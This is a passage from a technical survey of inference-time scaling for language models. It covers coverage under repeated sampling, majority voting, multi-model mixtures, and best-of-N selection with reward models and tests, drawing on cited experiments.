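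Delivered accuracy stopped rising much earlier than coverage. On GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues tried a plurality vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 responses, although the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 responses raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best of the three methods went from 40.50% to 41.41%. On the 128 MATH problems they used, the extra responses added about 20 problems to coverage and about one to delivered accuracy.

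Lucky guesses explain little of this gap, at least on GSM8K. The team read 105 of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct responses and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. A better verifier would therefore have had valid reasoning to detect.

But very large samples make coverage sensitive to marking errors. One GSM8K problem had a wrong reference answer. The 70-billion-parameter model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the smaller model sometimes did and was marked correct. Of the software issues, 11.3% had tests that could give different results for the same program, so making more attempts gave more chances to pass by luck. The results were similar with those issues removed.

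### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that many of their coverage curves fit the formula

coverage ≈ exp(−a × N^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants for each model and benchmark. The negative logarithm of coverage is then a power law, meaning that it shrinks by the same factor each time N doubles. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted a = 4.113 and b = 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on MATH. These values give coverage of about 1.6% with one response, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000.

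The failure rate averaged across problems falls as a power law in the number of responses N, much more slowly than the failure rate on a single problem. If each response solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential pattern on individual problems in the recorded responses and asked how averaging across problems could produce a power law.

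After N responses, the model has probably solved most problems on which a single response succeeds with probability p well above 1/N, so the unsolved ones are mainly those with p below about 1/N. The benchmark's miss rate (1 minus coverage) therefore depends on how many problems have a p that close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the miss rate eventually falls in proportion to N^(−b), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. If no problem has a p below some fixed positive value, the miss rate falls exponentially instead.

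The beta distribution gives an explicit formula. It has two parameters, α and β, and a small α means many problems with success probabilities near zero. The miss rate after N responses is

miss rate = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, and the approximation holds for large N. Take α = β = 0.5, for which the average success probability is 50%. The miss rate is 17.6% after 10 responses, 5.6% after 100 and 0.56% after 10,000. If every problem had a success probability of exactly 50%, it would already be 0.1% after 10.

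Under the power law, halving the miss rate requires 2^(1/α) times as many responses. For α = 0.5, that is four times as many. The largest Pythia model, with a fitted exponent of 0.37, requires about 6.5 times as many, and the smallest, with an exponent of 0.194, requires about 36 times as many.

Benchmarks need not have this distribution of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest it is common because designers deliberately include a range of difficulties and because researchers are more likely to publish striking patterns such as power laws.

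Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why extending a short coverage curve with a power law, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms, works badly. The points on the curve come from the same responses, so their errors are related, and they are not equally precise. The power law may also hold only at values of N larger than those in the sample. The researchers instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of correct responses on each problem and calculate coverage from that. Using 10,000 responses in total, this method predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 responses per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did.

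They also recommend spending more of the sampling budget on the hardest problems, which determine coverage at large N. This helped considerably on some synthetic data, but they could not easily isolate its benefit on real data.

Failed responses cannot show that a problem is impossible for a model, however many are recorded. If all 10,000 responses fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability per response is about 0.0003, and a problem with that probability would probably be solved within another 10,000 attempts. A fitted beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so it predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100% even if some problems are impossible for the model.

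### How much of the coverage a vote delivers

Bay and Yearick reanalysed the 2024 log and the log Hugging Face released for the small Llama model described earlier (Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500). The table gives their results in percent, showing voting results where they plateau and coverage at the full number of responses.

| Model and benchmark | Responses per problem | Single response | Vote | Coverage |
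|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 10,000 | 27 | – | 98 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 10,000 | 48 | – | 98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

MATH has no voting results because the program that extracted numerical answers could not read the formulas in that log. Bay and Yearick report coverage of 1.00 for the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, but the table lists 99% because Brown and colleagues found one problem out of 128 that this model never solved.

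On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% at about 64 responses, 18 points above this small model's accuracy with a single response. On another 43% of the problems, the vote was wrong even though at least one of the 256 responses was correct. That share was 13% for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K.

The small model's answers were widely scattered. The median problem had about 13 effective answers, using the measure introduced above (1 divided by the sum of the squared answer shares). The leading answer's squared share cannot exceed that sum, which is about 1/13, so on a typical problem at most about 28% of responses gave the answer that won the vote. The measured plateau came at about five times the number of effective answers, later than Bay and Yearick's rule of thumb suggests.

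### Ten thousand responses that are worth two

Bay and Yearick's other main result is about measuring a model rather than improving its answers. It quantifies the data noise described earlier, the error from testing only a sample of the possible problems. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike.

They measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the variance of success rates across problems divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. It is 0 if all problems are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. For estimating the average, n responses to one problem are worth

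effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

responses to different problems. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In the 2024 log, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 responses to one problem were worth between 1.6 and 2.5.

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, where ρ is 0.47 and s is 0.77, sampling one response to each of the 128 problems gives an estimate of average accuracy with a standard error of 3.7 points. Sampling 10,000 responses to each, 1.28 million in total, reduces the standard error only to about 2.6 points. One response to each of 272 different problems would give the same precision. Adding problems is therefore a more efficient way to make a benchmark score more precise than adding responses.

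The result has no bearing on how many votes or candidates a system needs to answer a question. The correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems. Repeated responses to the same problem are nearly independent, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007. The limit also applies only to conclusions about problems outside the benchmark. More responses keep improving the estimate of accuracy on the 128 problems themselves.

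Together, s and ρ determine α and β, so they can also be used to check the beta formula. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, the formula predicts coverage of about 79% with 100 responses and 94% with 10,000, compared with measured values of 82.9% and 98.4%. The formula correctly predicts that coverage rises slowly but overestimates the number of nearly impossible problems, which an average and a measure of spread cannot determine.

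### Whether more sampling hurts

The voting curves that Bay and Yearick measured in *When More Sampling Hurts* level off and do not clearly fall, despite the paper's title. The harm they derive mathematically occurs on individual problems where the model's most common answer is wrong, as explained earlier.

Across a whole benchmark, gains on other problems can offset these losses. The two logs with voting results support a weaker claim than the title makes. Going from 64 to 256 responses on MATH-500 roughly quadrupled the cost and changed accuracy very little. Chen and colleagues found real declines with GPT-3.5, but neither log adds another clear example.

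The risk may be greater when a reward model chooses the answer. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) varied N from 100 to 2,000 on problems from the 2024 AIME. As N grew, voting accuracy stayed flat, while best-of-N accuracy tended to fall.

### Logs from newer reasoning models

The Llama models in these logs date from 2024 and do not produce the long reasoning typical of current models. With *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) released a more recent log of about 560,000 responses from 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It contains at least 80 responses per problem for the models and benchmarks they tested. The benchmarks include AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA.

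Voting accuracy generally rose with N. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, it was still improving between 10 and 100 responses on all four benchmarks. Komiyama and colleagues estimate that with unlimited votes this model would solve 90.0% of AIME 2025, or 27 of the 30 problems. A perfect selector could solve at most three more, so the gap between voting and coverage is at most 10 percentage points, compared with 43 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500. The estimate is less certain for problems where the top two answers are nearly tied, since 80 responses may not show which is more common.

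Newer models also reach high coverage with far fewer responses. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in *iGRPO* (2026) solved 66% of AIME 2025 with one response and 87% with eight. Its coverage stayed at 90% from 32 to 128 responses and then rose to 97% at 256. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so that last rise is two problems, which is too few to show whether coverage follows a power law.

The largest recent log comes from *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, in which Song and Zheng (2026) sampled 2,048 responses to each AIME 2026 problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once, and 20 responses per problem were enough to reach 90% of that coverage. Song and Zheng then removed 80% of the model's experts, the specialised sub-networks it switches between. The reduced model still solved 27 problems, but it needed 1,319 responses per problem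 to reach the level the original reached with 20. Two models can therefore solve a similar number of problems with 2,048 responses but differ greatly at any number of responses practical for a product.

Coverage on the AIME also becomes less meaningful at such large N because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 2,048 attempts 87% of the time, but within 20 only 2% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, and a version of Qwen3.6 with 60% of its layers removed solved no problems in 512 attempts. Still, the result at 20 responses is much stronger evidence of ability than a problem solved once in 2,048. Song and Zheng did not report votes, and neither did the iGRPO researchers in their coverage analysis, so these results show how often a correct candidate was available but not how often a system would have returned it.

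## Experiments that vary the number of votes

Controlled experiments on voting record the answer a system returns at each number of responses. The best-known result comes from Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency in 2022. They tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with one response per problem to 74.4% with a vote over 40. Mehta (2026) quotes these figures in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* and reports smaller and less certain gains from a similar test on much newer models.

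Voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors. On 1,000 problems, it would take 39,000 extra responses to gain 179 correct answers, or about 218 for each one. This ratio can be used to compare models that start from very different accuracies.

### Smaller gains in stronger models

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, answered 250 questions from MATH-500 and from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several documents. Loo sampled 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 responses per question. The larger model, Pro, answered only MATH-500 questions, with at most 15 responses each. Loo kept the prompt, temperature and length limit the same throughout. A second model then read all the responses and identified the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes.

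On HotpotQA, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with 20 responses than with one, a difference of one question in 250. Accuracy fluctuated irregularly over that range, while token use grew about twentyfold. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose until about 10 responses, levelled off and fell slightly beyond 15. Pro scored 98% with one response, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as a single response.

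Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful for strong models on benchmarks like these, and the number of extra responses required supports this. Pro was already right 98% of the time, so it could gain two points at most. It gained 1.6, which means combining responses removed 80% of its errors, about twice the share removed for PaLM. The method still works, but it has few errors left to correct. With three responses per question, Pro needed about 167 extra responses for each additional correct answer. Going from three to 15 required 3,000 more for each further correct answer. These ratios depend on very few questions. If Pro also answered 250, its errors fell from five to two and then to one.

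Loo also argues that extra responses can harm a strong model by adding occasional wrong solutions on problems it would otherwise solve. A plain vote avoids this problem, because extra votes make the correct answer more likely to win when the model usually solves the problem. Flash-Lite's decline could be chance, or the second model may have had trouble comparing 15 or 20 long solutions. A plain vote count on the same responses would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

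Mehta did count votes. The study gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models and took a plurality vote over 1, 5 or 20 responses, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | 1 response | 5 responses | 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |

No model did better with 20 responses than with five. Of the eight comparisons against a single response, only GPT-5.2's gain with five responses was statistically significant (p = 0.031), which is weak evidence given the number of tests.

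The single-response scores are also surprisingly low. Llama-3-70B, a much older model, scored 93% on GSM8K in the 2024 log described earlier. Mehta's program searched each response for a few standard phrases and, if it found none, took the last number in the text. Responses also could not exceed 1,024 tokens. Some of the errors may therefore come from misread or unfinished answers. If so, part of GPT-5.2's gain came from correcting those failures rather than mistakes in reasoning.

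Mehta also sorted the problems by whether the single response was right. With 20 votes, Claude solved 14 of the 22 problems it had missed but failed on 18 of the 78 it had solved. The model writes each response without seeing the others, which rules out Mehta's suggestion that having to produce several lines of reasoning makes it overthink.

A simpler explanation is that the single response was lucky. In one of Mehta's examples, the model has to work out what a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at 12 dollars an hour. The single response gave the correct answer, 10 dollars, while the five voting responses gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If those five are typical, the model is right about 40% of the time, and the single response happened to be one of those times. A larger vote would then usually return 12.

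### Six votes on lists of recommendations

In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025) gave small open models a user's history and two slates, which are ordered lists of recommendations, such as playlists. Each slate contained ten songs or news articles. The researchers asked the models which slate the user would prefer, and compared the answers with a quality score they calculated from the user's recorded behaviour.

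Accuracy rose sharply between one vote and six and then levelled off, for every model and dataset. Part of the rise may come from how the votes were set up rather than how many there were. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers reversed the order of the two slates for half of the votes, which they couldn't do with a single vote. An even split counted as a tie. The researchers also ran each set of six votes in both directions, so one comparison took 12 model calls.

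The votes had settled by the plateau, but the verdicts were still often wrong. The highest accuracy for any configuration, averaged over the two datasets, was 66%. The models were also wrong more often when the two slates differed more in measured quality, with correlations between −0.50 and −0.69. Bonin and colleagues describe this pattern as a sign of a reliable judge, but a reliable judge should be more accurate when the difference is large. The models may have been judging something other than what the quality score measured.

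Verdicts with wide vote margins were still more accurate than those with narrow margins at every level of difficulty. When the two slates held the same items in different orders, accuracy was 89% on easy comparisons with a wide margin and 59% on hard ones with a narrow margin.

The number of votes a system needs can also depend on how the model was trained. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained models both to solve problems and to predict whether their own solutions were correct. Voting then gave more weight to solutions the model rated as more likely to be correct. Among the more capable models, 10 responses from those trained this way matched the performance of 30 from those given a standard form of self-training.

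### Dangerous errors on which the votes agree

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote a test of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions for *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

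The researchers compared a single response at temperature zero with a vote over several responses for eight models. The vote used 20 responses for six of the models, five for another and three for the last. The table gives averages in percent.

| Information supplied | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, single | High-risk errors, vote | Dangerous overconfidence, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
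| Question only | 79.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Passages from a radiology website | 80.8 | 81.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Clinician's explanation with one distracting sentence | 94.5 | 94.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Voting changed accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one point in every case. Better information made a much larger difference, but no real system could match the clinicians' explanations, because the clinicians who wrote them knew the right answers.

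Dangerous overconfidence is a high-risk error on which nearly all the responses agree. Wind and colleagues measure agreement with an entropy-based score that equals 1 when every response chooses the same option, and they set the threshold at 0.80. If the score is defined in the usual way, about 19 of 20 responses must agree to reach that threshold. Of the high-risk errors left after voting, 70% to 80% reached it (the last column of the table divided by the one before it). More votes would almost never correct these errors, because the wrong option already leads by a wide margin.

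Across all 34 models in the wider study, with only the question supplied, the agreement score averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Agreement was higher on correct answers, as it was for Bonin and colleagues, but the difference is too small to identify the high-risk errors, so a near-unanimous vote gives little assurance that an answer is not one of them. The study cannot show whether voting raises or lowers dangerous overconfidence, because a single response provides no agreement to measure.

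### Faithfulness and consistency

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Mehta measured this by asking for the answer again with no reasoning allowed. Mehta counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed, because the reasoning had apparently affected the result, and as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same. This is a crude measure, since a model may reason faithfully about a sum that it could also solve without writing out any reasoning.

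For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of responses that counted as faithful rose from 27% with one response per problem to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with 20. For the other three models, the share changed by at most about ten percentage points.

Voting is unlikely to explain Claude's result. Mehta tested every response separately, and the model wrote each one under the same settings whether the vote had one member or 20. Mehta also requested the short answer in the same way each time, at temperature zero. Yet the short answer matched the reasoned one 73% of the time with one member and 11% with 20. A technical fault is more plausible, since any short answer the program misread would probably count as different from the reasoned one, and the reasoning would then count as faithful. The experiment is weak evidence that voting changes the quality of reasoning in either direction.

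None of these researchers reran a whole vote many times at each N to measure how often it returned the same answer. Wind and colleagues' agreement score describes individual responses rather than whole votes, which are more repeatable, as on the jacket question.

Bonin and colleagues came closest to a direct test of whether more votes make verdicts more consistent. They checked whether a verdict reversed when the slates changed places, whether a slate compared with itself produced a tie, and whether preferences across three slates were compatible. They added these three scores to accuracy, for a maximum of four. Every model's total rose by more than one point when it moved from a single query to six votes. The three checks measure logical consistency, so a system could pass them and still give different verdicts when run again.

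### Mixing votes from several models

Adding votes from a second model can correct an error that more votes from the first would reinforce. In Zhang and Amini's competition problem, described earlier, an equal mixture of responses from Gemma and Llama made the correct answer, 294, the most common. At the observed frequencies, 294 would win a large vote in any mixture where Gemma supplied between a third and about 92% of the responses. Llama's wrong answer would win if Gemma's share were smaller, and Gemma's wrong answer would win if it were larger. Within that range, a system could save money by taking more of its votes from the cheaper model.

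The best proportions for a whole workload have to come from questions with known answers. Zhang and Amini analyse how many such questions (Q) are necessary, and how many responses from each model to each question (N). With too few questions, the chosen proportions may suit only those questions. With too few responses, chance may put the wrong answer ahead. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the learned mixture's error rate exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most about

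Q^(−1/2) + N^(−β/2)

Here β describes how rare close contests are. Under the best mixture, the share of questions that the correct answer wins by a margin of t or less shrinks at least as fast as t^β. If β = 1, the two terms are equal when N equals Q, so 1,000 questions would need about 1,000 responses from each model to each question. If β = 2, about 32 would be enough. Beyond that point, collecting more questions helps more than collecting more responses. The finished system also votes with a limited number of responses, T, which adds a third term, T^(−β/2).

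These figures are only rough, because the constants matter. Zhang and Amini's method illustrates this. If a program simply picks the proportions that solve the most training questions, it will exploit lucky counts, such as the lead of 16 votes to 14 that 294 had in the example. They therefore count a question as solved only if the correct answer leads by more than

√(2 × ln(8mAQ/δ) / N)

where m is the number of models, A the number of possible answers and δ the accepted risk of failure. With two models, ten answers, 1,000 questions and a risk of 5%, the required lead is 55 percentage points at 100 responses and 17 points at 1,000. At 25 responses it exceeds 100 points, so no question could count as solved. The formula supports the proof but is too cautious for choosing a practical threshold.

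Asking more questions cannot fully make up for sampling too few responses to each. In a simplified case with two models and two answers, Zhang and Amini prove that some error can remain even with unlimited questions, because different sets of questions can produce identical patterns of answer counts when each question has few responses. This error shrinks in proportion to N^(−β).

### Models that make the same mistakes

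Mixing models worked on the competition problem because their most common wrong answers differed, but different models often give the same wrong answer. Wind and colleagues combined models in four groups of three, with one vote each, and recorded how often all three chose the same wrong option. This happened on 5.9% of questions on average when the models received only the question. The average model in the wider study was wrong on 26.5% of questions. If three such models made unrelated errors, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and they would choose the same wrong option even less often.

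One group consisted of three large models from different developers: Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models received only the question, their vote was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and nearly half of those errors were unanimous. When they also received passages from the radiology website, the vote was wrong on 13%, and more than two thirds of the errors were unanimous. All three models received the same passages, which may have led them to the same mistakes. Sharing retrieved text could therefore reduce the benefit of using different models.

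On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error when they received only the question. All 34 were wrong on two of these, so combining their usual answers could not have produced the correct one.

### Variety or quality

Adding a different model brings in different errors, but it can also lower the average quality of the votes. In *RE-PRESENT*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled two groups of five open models, one with 7 to 9 billion parameters per model and the other with 14 to 32 billion. Each model answered each of 7,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks once, at temperature zero. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

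| Method | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 72.8 | 81.1 |
| Best single model on each benchmark | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Vote among the five | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| Pooled probabilities | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| At least one of the five correct | 92.9 | 95.4 |

The vote beat the best single model by about one point in both groups. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers used the test results to choose it.

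The benefit depended on how evenly matched the models were. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the smaller models averaged 85.0%, the best scored 86.0% and the vote reached 90.4%. On the mathematics questions of MathQA, the average was 71.7%, the best model scored 85.0% and the vote reached only 83.5%. When one model is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it. Wind and colleagues' four groups also beat the average model but were, on average, slightly less accurate than their best members.

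These comparisons give the best model only one response and the group three or five. A fairer test would give both the same number. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) makes this comparison for generative aggregation. In Mixture-of-Agents, several different models answer and another model combines their responses. The paper's alternative, Self-MoA, takes all the responses from the best model. Self-MoA scored 6.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, and the results depended more on the quality of the responses than on their variety. Mixing models still helped in some cases, and variety seems most useful among models of similar strength.

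The pooled probabilities in the table use more information than a vote. For each option, Xiong and colleagues add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the five models assign to it, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose three models give A 55% and B 45%, while two give A 5% and B 95%. A wins the vote, but B wins after pooling, because two models give A a very low probability. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that multiplying models' probabilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, consistently worked better than averaging them. Both methods require the models' probabilities, which many commercial services limit or withhold.

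### Changing the question instead of adding votes

Sampling more responses to the same prompt mostly gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give. Xiong and colleagues instead changed how the question was presented. Their method, RE-PRESENT, starts with the pooled probabilities of the five models and stops if at least four models chose the same answer. Otherwise, each model answers two new versions of the question. One contains only the two leading options, and the other lists all the options in reverse order. The system then adds the new log-probabilities for the two leading options to the original ones.

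The researchers compared this with self-consistency, which used a similar number of tokens to sample more responses to the original wording. They applied both methods only where the models disagreed, which was on 29% of questions for the smaller models and 17% for the larger ones. Judging by the token counts, each model appears to have given about two extra responses to each of these questions.

| Method | Accuracy, smaller models | Extra tokens read / written | Accuracy, larger models | Extra tokens read / written |
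|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probabilities only | 80.31 | – | 86.67 | – |
| Self-consistency | 80.79 | 63% / 34% | 87.16 | 37% / 26% |
| RE-PRESENT | 81.51 | 60% / 32% | 87.46 | 35% / 25% |

RE-PRESENT gained more than twice as much as self-consistency with the smaller models and about 1.6 times as much with the larger ones. With the larger models, the two methods differ by 0.30 points, or 21 questions out of 7,000, which could be chance. The difference with the smaller models is about 50 questions, which is stronger evidence.

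Other ways of reordering the options also helped, so the benefit does not depend on reversing them. A model that picks an option because of its position will pick it again in every repeated response, but it may change its answer when the option moves. The smaller models' first answers to disputed questions fit this explanation. Answers that stayed the same in both new versions were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those that changed in one version and 20.3% for those that changed in both.

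The gains came from questions that closely divided the smaller models. When the split was three to two, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 63.5%. When it was four to one, the new versions brought little or no improvement, so limiting the extra work to closer splits saved money with almost no loss of accuracy.

Debate, in which the models read and criticise one another's answers, cost far more. The best debate method that Xiong and colleagues tested reached 81.44% accuracy with the smaller models, almost the same as RE-PRESENT, but it added 2,142% to the tokens read and 764% to the tokens written. With the larger models it was 0.40 points more accurate than RE-PRESENT, again at many times the cost. The researchers used debate on every question, though, and limiting it to disputed ones would have reduced the difference in cost.

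## Experiments that pick the highest-scored response

In several experiments that used a scorer instead of a vote, adding more candidates eventually made the results worse. The formula r × m(N) above predicts that the gains shrink but never turn into losses.

### Trained scorers that help and then hurt

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used two 6-billion-parameter models to solve its problems. One model wrote solutions, and the other, the verifier, estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The researchers trained the verifier on 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, so some solutions with flawed reasoning counted as correct.

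With 100 candidates per problem, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 candidates and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that sampling more candidates eventually produces too many wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers of several top-ranked candidates worked better than returning only the first. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

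Measuring this decline on open-ended tasks would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used a small model to select responses by best-of-N and treated the gold model's scores as the responses' true quality.

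They described the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from that of single responses. For best-of-N it is

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N

D is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of D, they found that the gain in true quality followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

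where α and β depend on the scorer. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the score used for selection keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The formula also shows the error in assuming a constant correlation r. Between 4 and 1,000 candidates, the perfect scorer's gain m(N) is about 1.3 times d, so the factor α − β × d plays the role of r, but it shrinks as N grows and eventually becomes negative.

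Quality declines slowly as candidates are added beyond the best N. If quality peaks at 16 candidates, the formula implies that 100 candidates keep about 84% of the peak gain, and that the gain disappears only at about 4,200. Moderately overshooting the best N therefore raises cost much more than it lowers quality.

Larger scorers and more training data gave better results, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger of the two response-writing models tested gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same N, which suggests that the best N depends mainly on the scorer.

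In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and measured the effect of training data more precisely. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and the scorers they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 prompts.

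The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), so each tenfold increase in training data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest scorer, √(ln M) and ln M fitted about equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), and both fitted far better than √M (0.803). The theory also implies that the useful divergence D grows in proportion to ln M. Because D is close to ln N − 1, the useful number of candidates can grow as a power of M. More training data may therefore justify many more candidates, although each adds very little. The fits test only the height of the peak, not the number of candidates at which it occurs.

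### When a large N exploits the scorer's errors

A scorer can be accurate on typical responses and still be badly wrong about the one it ranks first. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a scorer's accuracy by its root-mean-square error, ε, over the responses a model normally writes. If all the error falls on one response in N, each of those responses can be overrated by √N × ε, and a pool of N candidates contains at least one of them about 63% of the time. For example, if ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, one response in 100 could be overrated by 0.1, or one in 10,000 by the full 1.0.

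Their bounds compare best-of-N with an ideal selector. If answers are simply right or wrong and a single response is right with probability p, best-of-N falls short by at most about

exp(−N × p) + √N × ε

leaving out constants. The first term covers the risk that no candidate is correct, and the second covers the scorer's errors. The best N is roughly (1/p) × ln(1/ε), or 46 candidates when p is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. With N tuned in this way, best-of-N comes close to the best guarantee that any method could offer with the same scorer.

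Best-of-N can do worse when quality is a matter of degree. An ideal selector may make a few excellent responses far more likely than the model does, while changing the probability of most others only moderately. In the worst case, best-of-N with the ideal N falls short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. For ε = 0.01, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

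Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses at random among the candidates that score above a threshold λ, rather than always returning the top one. Each candidate's probability of being chosen is proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. A parameter β controls how selective the method is by determining λ, which is set so that the average of max(0, score − λ) over all the candidates equals β.

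The five jacket answers have scores from 0.55 to 0.81. Setting β to 0.05 gives a threshold of about 0.65. Candidate B then has a target probability of about 63%, C has 35% and E has the rest. With β = 0.01, only B would be above the threshold.

Best-of-N becomes more selective as N grows, but in this method β limits how selective the system can be. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than (1 − λ)/β times as likely as in a single draw, so a rare, overrated response stays rare no matter how many candidates the system samples. The method's guarantee therefore does not weaken as N grows, but someone still has to choose β.

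Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 candidates per question. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of single-response accuracy, for Mistral-7B with the smallest and largest of the four scorers they used.

| Task | Smallest scorer, best-of-N | Smallest scorer, pessimistic | Largest scorer, best-of-N | Largest scorer, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
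| MMLU mathematics and chemistry | −1.7 | +1.3 | +22.2 | +24.6 |
| MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Generating 8,192 candidates instead of one made the answers to the mathematics problems worse with the smallest scorer, but the same candidates doubled accuracy on MATH with the largest. The differences on MMLU are well within the margin of error.

The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers tuned β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly, as the theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers. The pessimistic method is therefore mainly useful as protection when the scorer may be poor and nobody knows the best N.

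### Programs that pass weak tests

Software tests are also scorers, and they can accept programs that contain bugs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a system that samples programs until one passes a benchmark's original tests, then checked the returned program against a much larger set of tests. In one case, a function meant to select the positive numbers from a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

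The earlier formula for an imperfect verifier implies a ceiling on accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found that the ceiling is lower for weaker models, because more of their passing programs are wrong. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

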